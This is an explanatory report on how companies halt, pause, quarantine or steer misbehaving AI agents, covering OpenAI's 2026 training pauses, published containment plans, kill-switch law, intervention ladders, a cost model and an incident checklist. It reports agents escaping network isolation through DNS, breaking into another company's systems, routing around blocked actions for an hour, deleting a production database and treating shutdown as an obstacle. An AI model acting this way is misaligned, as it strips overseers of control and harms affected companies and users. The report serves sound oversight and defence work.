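OpenAI's pauses between July and October 2026 are the most detailed public case of resuming in stages. OpenAI had earlier paused a long-running model, and it described that pause in July.

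| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What came back, and on what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The container service used for training, and frontier-model output for research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | A more limited route for running code, "fairly quickly"; then other workloads after individual review |
| July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Training resumed after two weeks of work on isolation and monitoring |
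| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | Each workload once it met the new standard, with safety and alignment work first in line |
| On hold at 18 August | The largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Nothing yet; smaller runs had to provide evidence first |
| September | Training of the most capable models | Training, reportedly on 1 October and without internet access |

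Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives the date for the container service. The August restrictions followed tests of Astra, then an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at that level. Because OpenAI already had this rule, it did not have to choose a threshold while a valuable model awaited release.

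Workloads that resumed had to meet stricter conditions than before. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for any workload that ran model-written code. It also redesigned the network so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 7 August for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

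Resuming safety and alignment work first is sensible, because OpenAI needed the results of that work to judge whether other work could resume. But safety work isn't necessarily low-risk, since the Hugging Face attack began in a cyber-security evaluation. OpenAI therefore applied its strictest security requirements to all cyber-related work, including safety research.

Work resumed slowly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many Astra and cyber workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* quotes Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying that month that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Help Net Security reports that the allocation of graphics processors to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by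 about 17%, which made up for most of the fall. Such a pause therefore wastes less computing capacity than it first appears to, but it also speeds up work on other models, which need adequate controls of their own.

The Insider reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got past its network restrictions in September. OpenAI had described its new network isolation a month earlier. Either OpenAI had not yet applied the controls to that run, or the controls had a gap that testing missed. The checks in practice 7 should find either problem before training restarts.

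The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. This report is the only evidence for the date, since it gives no source and OpenAI's August statement predates the second pause. The date is plausible because by November OpenAI was describing Control Room as already running across its training work. If the report is right, the September incident led to a much simpler condition for restarting. Staff can check a complete disconnection by testing whether anything gets out, while a model with some internet access needs filters that withstand every attempt to get around them. However, a disconnected model can't practise tasks that need live websites.

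### Published containment plans

Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, graded five laboratories in August 2026 on their plans for containing a model that tries to escape human control. Inc. Russia says such a plan should specify which permissions the laboratory will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut it down completely. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, Google and xAI scored lower, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

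Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, says Guidelight based its grades on six priority practices in its own standard. They include monitoring a laboratory's internal use of its models, suspending work when flagged behaviour increases and bringing in independent reviewers. OpenAI's grade reflected the work it had suspended after incidents and the steps it had described for restarting. Guidelight found no formal public plan from OpenAI for future incidents.

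The grades measure only what the laboratories have published, so a low score doesn't prove that a laboratory has no plan. They also favour a laboratory that has already had a serious incident and explained its response. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has, and has used, a process for restricting permissions, pausing workloads and taking a model offline. Google said the report did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not say whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

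Laboratories may have legal reasons to publish little. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told TechCrunch that a company that breaks a very specific promise could be sued for misleading advertising. That risk explains vague public documents but doesn't justify having no plan. A laboratory could show the details to an independent auditor, which the October guide recommends, and publish only the auditor's conclusion.

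### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For an agent that alters databases, the safe-state requirement favours stopping between changes over killing the agent partway through one. Article 14 sets no conditions for restarting. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

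These duties cover high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a database migration would probably fall outside them. They also don't apply yet. The Act's first major amendment came into force in summer 2026, as Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) notes. According to a July article in National Law Review, the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

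In the United States, no federal law yet requires a kill switch. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and senators announced a separate bill in September that proposes an "emergency button". IT Brew reports no vote on either. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Inc. Russia. Scott reports that OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 in 2025, now wants California to add monitoring requirements for models in training.

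A requirement to build a stop button leaves open who may press it. IT Brew asks whether it should be the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer. The customer knows which of its services depend on the agent, but the vendor may be the only one to notice that 50 customers have the same fault. A contract could let either of them pause the agent alone and require both to agree before it resumes.

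## How to choose among termination, suspension and quarantine

A person with the authority to stop the migration agent must still choose how, usually within minutes of an alert. The company can make much of this decision in advance with an intervention ladder. The ladder is easy to follow at 3 a.m. only if its levels are in a sensible order, which depends on the downsides of each intervention.

### Two published ladders

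*MI9*, which a team from the bank Barclays and Columbia University published in August 2025, has four levels:

1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person has to approve its high-risk decisions.
2. The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until somebody has reviewed them.
3. The agent loses some of its tools or receives read-only versions of them.
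4. The agent moves to a controlled environment, where simulated tools return realistic responses but change nothing outside.

Levels 3 and 4 are forms of soft quarantine. No level suspends the whole session. Level 2 comes closest, but the migration agent could still convert the last four tables, because the migration is its current task. Termination is separate from the four levels and is an emergency measure for critical violations that they fail to contain.

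Three detectors help a controller choose the level. One checks whether the agent's permissions still fit its goal. Another looks for forbidden sequences of actions, such as a bank transfer that no manager approves within 60 seconds. The third measures how far the agent has drifted from its usual behaviour. The controller also responds more severely to riskier agents. An organisation rates an agent's risk by scoring twelve capabilities, such as planning and memory, from 0 to 3 and dividing the total by 36. If the migration agent scored 2 on each, it would be rated 0.67, just below the top tier, which starts above 0.75.

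In *MI9*'s example for an investment bank, a top-tier trading agent gets closer monitoring if it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy. It loses access to tools if it tries to trade a financial instrument without authority, and goes into isolation if its position exceeds 150% of its limit. An agent whose position jumps to 160% would go straight to isolation. Each organisation has to set its own thresholds.

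*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes increasingly severe responses, from slowing down individual tool calls, through pausing the agent and isolating it from sensitive resources, to a kill switch that allows no recovery. Monitors check the agent as it runs, and the response depends on how serious the problem is, but the paper sets no thresholds. It asks operators to guarantee a maximum time to halt, a probability that the intervention will succeed, and conditions for recovery. In its example, a medical agent that tries to open records without a patient's consent must be halted within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. A gateway that holds each call before executing it could plausibly meet that guarantee, but a stop command that has to reach programs on several machines probably could not.

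| | *MI9* | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels, mildest first | Monitoring, no new plans, fewer tools, simulated tools | Slower calls, pause, isolation, permanent kill |
| Trigger | Signals from three detectors, weighted by the agent's risk | Severity, with no thresholds given |
| Time to halt | No guarantee | Operator sets one; the example is 200 milliseconds |
| Tests | 1,033 simulated scenarios, mainly testing detection | A plan for tests, with no results |

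The *MI9* tests used simulated logs, not a running agent. One AI model wrote the scenarios, of which 362 were harmless, and another wrote logs of how MI9 and two rival monitoring set-ups would have handled them. A model then scored the logs. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but stopped only 57.8% of attempted ones, compared with 11.6% and 2.0% for its rivals. This suggests that a system can detect almost every violation and still fail to stop many of them. The 57.8% combines all forms of intervention, so we can't tell from it whether taking away an agent's tools works better than isolating it.

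Khan and colleagues plan to test agents on 50 to 100 scenarios and measure how often each intervention works in time. That is too few scenarios to support a 99.9% guarantee. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Both ladders also rank interventions on a single scale of severity, although an intervention can be mild in one respect and harsh in another. A paused agent does no new harm and no useful work, while an isolated agent with read-only tools may do a little of both. Khan and colleagues treat pausing as the milder step, which makes sense for an operator worried mainly about leaks. A hospital that needs the agent's summaries all night might consider isolation milder.

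### The case for each starting point

Terminating an agent at once makes most sense when it can do great harm before anyone reads the alert. According to ETN, the security company Check Point argues that an agent under an attacker's control must be stopped immediately and automatically, because people can't react as fast as a machine.

If most alerts are false, pausing the agent first is attractive because it preserves the agent's work. The session monitor OpenAI added to its long-running model pauses first. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened, which should shorten reviews and so reduce the delay each false alarm causes.

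Quarantine suits an agent that other people or systems need. *MI9* warns that terminating a trading agent partway through its work may leave a bank exposed to price changes that the remaining trades would have offset. Blocking an agent that oversees risk could remove supervision from a whole trading desk. In a hospital example from Khan and colleagues, an agent tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's care. The harness then blocks new queries and changes to data, but the agent can still summarise the charts it has permission to use.

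An operator can also leave the agent running and steer it away from the unsafe action. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, describes how this works:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. A second model, the guardrail, compares the action with the user's instruction and the current screen.
3. If the action is safe and relevant, the harness carries it out.
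4. Otherwise the harness withholds it, and the guardrail explains why.
5. The agent proposes another action from the same screen.

For the migration agent, the explanation might be that it needs approval to email customers but may save the message as a draft. The agent could then continue the migration while someone checks the draft.

### What experiments on steering found

Check Point compared blocking an agent's dangerous actions with steering the agent toward a safe alternative. ETN reports that steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and that steered agents completed their tasks almost as often as unprotected ones. ETN gives no figures, and the experiment was done in a research setting, not on a commercial product. Check Point also sells security products, so independent results would be more useful.

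*ToolSafe* (2026) compares ending a run with giving the agent feedback. When a security framework ended the run as soon as it detected a malicious instruction, agents were safer but completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. A system that used the same detector to send feedback improved both safety and task completion. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tracked where each piece of data came from and checked its movement against written policies. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded and agents completed more tasks than they did without a defence. One likely reason is that an attack that diverts an undefended agent also stops it from finishing its real task.

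It is less clear that the feedback itself makes an agent safer. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. In one set of tests, a model acting as judge flagged 9.7% of episodes with no guard, 5.6% with a guard that only blocked calls, and 6.5% with a guard that also gave feedback. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. The judge also made mistakes. For example, it objected to 18 cases of an agent turning on roaming for a phone, even though the policy allowed it and the system's records showed that the phone was abroad. Steering's main advantage over blocking seems to be that more work gets done.

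A guard on tool calls also can't stop harm from the text an agent writes. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks of this kind succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without *LEANGUARD* and 30.2% with it. Some attacks on medical agents, such as getting them to ignore a patient's allergies, could succeed through the reply alone. If people act on what an agent tells them, the operator has to hold its replies as well as its tool calls, or pause the agent.

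The more basic objection is that a blocked agent may keep trying. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that blocking an action doesn't show that the agent has accepted the limit, and that it may look for another tool or an unguarded route. OpenAI's long-running model did this for an hour before it published its results on GitHub. If a guard has an independent 5% chance of missing each unsafe attempt, an agent has a 14% chance of getting at least one through in three attempts and a 64% chance in 20. An operator who steers an agent should therefore pause it after a set number of blocked attempts.

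### Hijacked and overzealous agents

Check Point would stop or steer an agent depending on why it is misbehaving. It would stop a hijacked agent, which is following an attacker's instructions. An overzealous agent is pursuing its user's task but, when it meets an obstacle, may use a forbidden tool, delete files or take data from a source it isn't allowed to use. Check Point considers this by far the more common problem and would usually steer such an agent back to its task.

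Distinguishing hijacked agents from overzealous ones helps a company decide what to fix. If an agent was hijacked, the company has to find the malicious instruction and anything else that has read it, while an overzealous agent may need clearer limits or a different model. But the distinction is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. ETN gives the Hugging Face attack, in which agents broke into another company's systems, as an example of overzealous behaviour. An overzealous agent with administrator access can be much more dangerous than a hijacked one that can only read public web pages.

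The cause is also hard to establish during an incident, because either cause can produce the same action. If the migration agent emails customers without approval, it may have misread its instructions or obeyed a malicious web page, and the mail server's log would look the same in both cases. An overzealous agent can also become a hijacked one if it reads a malicious page while searching for a way around an obstacle.

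OpenAI's September incident shows that early signs can mislead. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues and fragments of text. It reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Attackers also use DNS to smuggle out stolen data, so the traffic alone could have suggested a hijacking. OpenAI also found that it had misinterpreted some similar alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI sometimes took this to mean that the agent had not got out, although its requests had reached outside services.

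Operators may know what the agents are doing and still not know how serious it is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue in June after tracing the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

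The first response should depend mainly on what the agent has access to, because an operator can usually establish that much sooner than why it is misbehaving. Reading the model's reasoning may help explain the misbehavior, but according to Fortune, research, including some by Anthropic, has found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

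### Comparing the costs

A simple model makes the trade-offs explicit. For each intervention,

expected cost = q(hd + rhT + v) + c

where:

- q is the chance that the alert is real
- h is the harm a misbehaving agent does per minute
- d is the number of minutes before the intervention takes effect
- r is the share of that harm the agent can still do afterwards
- T is the length of the review in minutes
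- v is the value of the evidence the intervention destroys
- c is the cost of the disruption

The harm and the lost evidence matter only if the alert is real, so the model multiplies them by q. The company faces the disruption either way. The figures below are invented and assume a 30-minute review.

| | d | r | v | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 0.5 | 0 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 | $1,000 | $600 |
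| Quarantine | 0.5 | 0.02 | $0 | $400 |

Terminating the agent is quick but destroys work and evidence. Suspending it is slower because the current action has to finish first. Quarantining it is quick and preserves everything, but the company has missed a route through which the agent can still do 2% of the harm.

Take a minor alert, with a 5% chance of being real and possible harm of $1,000 a minute. During the two minutes before a pause takes effect, a misbehaving agent would do $2,000 of harm. Adding $1,000 for lost evidence gives $3,000, and 5% of that is $150. With $600 for disruption, the expected cost of pausing is $750. The same calculation for the other interventions, and for more serious alerts, gives these results:

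| Chance the alert is real | Harm per minute | Kill | Pause | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $4,525 | $750 | $455 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $9,250 | $2,100 | $950 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $7,000 | $10,650 | $5,900 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $34,000 | $101,100 | $55,400 |

Termination is the cheapest option only when the harm is great and the alert is likely enough to be real. If the harm costs $100,000 a minute, termination becomes cheaper than quarantine once the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 7%. At $1,000 a minute, quarantine is cheaper even if the alert is certain to be real.

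The cost of quarantine depends heavily on how well the company has closed the agent's routes. For the minor alert, quarantine costs $875 if the agent can still do 30% of the harm, which makes pausing the better choice. The two cost the same when the agent can still do about 22% of the harm. For the most serious alert in the table, quarantine beats killing the agent only if that share is below about 0.6%. A company that has merely deleted some tools from a list can't be confident that the share is that low.

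In the most serious case, killing the agent is better than pausing it only because this pause takes two minutes. A pause that took effect within 39 seconds would do less harm than killing the agent, since it destroys less evidence and causes less disruption. Freezing the agent from outside is often that fast, and so is Control Room. Many companies may therefore benefit more from a faster pause that they have tested than from another kill switch.

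The model can also be used to estimate the cost of steering. Suppose that steering blocks the current action at once, disrupts only $50 of work and leaves 10% of the harm possible. The 10% is based on *LEANGUARD*'s tests, where the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, although a tenth of the attacks need not do a tenth of the harm. Steering then costs $200 for the minor alert, less than any other option, but about $150,000 for the most serious one, more than four times as much as killing the agent. The operator can make this comparison without knowing whether anyone has hijacked the agent.

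Another option is to let the agent keep running during the review. For the minor alert, letting it run for 30 minutes has an expected cost of $1,500, which is twice the cost of pausing it but a third of the cost of killing it. A company whose only control is a kill switch may therefore be right to investigate a minor alert before deciding whether to use it.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, harm builds up steadily, but the PocketOS agent deleted a production database with a single call. Once such a call has gone through, stopping the agent a minute sooner may not reduce the harm. If no further harm is possible, h is zero. With a 50% chance that the alert is real, quarantine then costs $400, a pause $1,100 and a kill $9,000. An operator should therefore estimate only the harm still to come.

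It also assumes that every intervention works. If a kill has a 5% chance of failing without anyone noticing during the review, its expected cost in the most serious case rises by about $75,000, more than twice the original total. Checking outside logs for new activity after a stop can be worth more than making the stop faster.

Operators can choose among termination, suspension and quarantine only after they detect an incident. In Anthropic's test, its monitoring never caught half of the simulated attacks. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

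Disruption can grow while the operator waits, so a fixed c is too low for a pause that lasts all night. The disruption can also exceed the harm that prompted the stop. Saul, of AWS, reports that customers who improvise during an incident sometimes do more damage than the attacker, for example by killing an agent and corrupting data that other systems need. Check Point warns that if security controls interrupt work too readily, users may eventually start looking for ways around them.

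Average harm doesn't show whether the company risks a loss it couldn't survive. An average of $100,000 a minute might mean steady damage, or a 1% chance each minute of losing $10 million. A small company has good reason to pay more than the average suggests to avoid the $10 million loss. The company also has to decide whether h includes harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data an agent leaks. Leaving out that harm biases the model towards letting a dangerous agent run.

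The largest simplification is assuming that the operator chooses only once. An operator can quarantine or terminate a paused agent later, but may be unable to resume a terminated one. When two options are otherwise about equally good, it makes sense to choose the one that keeps the others available.

### Questions to ask in order

Few people will calculate expected costs during an incident. The company can do most of the work beforehand and leave the engineer on duty with a short list of questions:

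1. Could the agent do serious harm that nobody can undo before a person has reviewed the alert? If so, use the fastest stop that the company has tested. Prefer a freeze to a kill if both are fast enough. Otherwise, go to question 2.
2. Is one action the whole problem, and is there a safe alternative? If so, block the action and steer the agent. If it makes a third unsafe attempt, go to question 3.
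3. Does anyone need the agent to keep working, and can the company confirm that it has closed every dangerous route? If both are true, quarantine the agent with the model running. Otherwise, pause it.
4. Is an action half finished? If interrupting it would do more harm than completing it, let it finish and block everything else.
5. Has the intervention worked? Check the logs of outside systems. If the agent is still active, revoke its credentials and kill it.
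6. Could its transcript or memory be causing the problem? If so, copy the state and keep the agent in quarantine until someone has repaired it.
7. Could other agents have the same fault or access? If so, pause them too until the evidence clears them.

Question 4 applies to every stop, including the one in question 1, so the engineer needs to know in advance which actions are dangerous to interrupt. Questions 5 to 7 apply whichever intervention the engineer has chosen. For example, an agent that behaves properly after being steered may still have a false note in its memory.

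Suppose the alert fires while the migration agent is converting the seventh table. The agent can alter tables and send email, and some of the 40 emails it sent were wrong. Its database account can't delete tables, the company has a recent backup, and the harness can hold outgoing email immediately, so the answer to question 1 is no. Steering might fix the emails, but the engineer doesn't know whether the table conversions are sound. Nobody needs the migration to continue tonight, so the answer to question 3 is to pause. The engineer immediately holds all outgoing email, lets the seventh conversion finish and stops the agent before the eighth. The mail and database logs then show no further activity. Because the transcript might contain a malicious instruction, the engineer copies the transcript, revokes the agent's credentials and leaves the agent in quarantine.

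If the account could delete the customer database, the answer to question 1 would be yes, and the engineer would freeze the agent immediately and accept the risk of leaving the seventh table half converted. The right choice depends on the account's permissions, which the company could have listed months earlier.

Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each part of an AI system. It should record what the part does for the business, which containment options exist, what losses each option would cause and who may accept them. Engineers, incident responders and the people who run the business should test it together. For the migration agent, the people who run the business might point out that a half-converted customer table would stop orders, which an engineer looking only at the agent might not know.

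### If nobody answers

The procedure also needs a default for when the engineer doesn't respond. OpenAI's rule for its highest-priority alerts gives anyone who wants the activity to continue 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the process is "immediately halted" if nobody does so, but OpenAI's statement leaves the pause to the teams and describes no automatic stop if they fail to act.

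OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity, and the teams' own 30 minutes start only after that alert. OpenAI could therefore meet both targets while the activity continued for an hour. The September run continued for much more than an hour after its alert, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening.

Waiting half an hour for a review can be reasonable when the only alternative is to destroy a costly training run, but it makes less sense when the company can pause the run and resume it later. In the cost model, if an alert has a 5% chance of being real, pausing immediately is cheaper than waiting when the harm exceeds about $464 a minute. For the most serious alert in the table, waiting has an expected cost of $1.5 million.

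If the monitor pauses the agent before sending an alert, the agent stays paused even if nobody answers. The system can then save the agent's state and revoke its credentials, so that it can't resume by accident or keep its access overnight. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* describes similar advice in a Berkeley profile of practices for AI agents, which recommends automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold and manual shutdown as a last resort. The article adds that an agent can undermine a kill switch without wanting to escape, just by treating shutdown as another obstacle to its goal. The timer, thresholds and stop mechanism should therefore be outside the agent's control.

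If no one answers a minor alert, the harness can by default keep blocking the disputed action and let the agent continue with the rest of its task. If every unanswered alert instead paused an agent until morning, agents could lose 160 hours of work to 20 false alarms in a night, assuming each pause lasted eight hours.

A few agents are dangerous to leave stopped. If the agent that oversees risk for a trading desk stops at the busiest time of day, the desk may keep trading without supervision. The default should be to switch to a backup or a read-only mode and, if neither works, to suspend the trading that the agent oversees.
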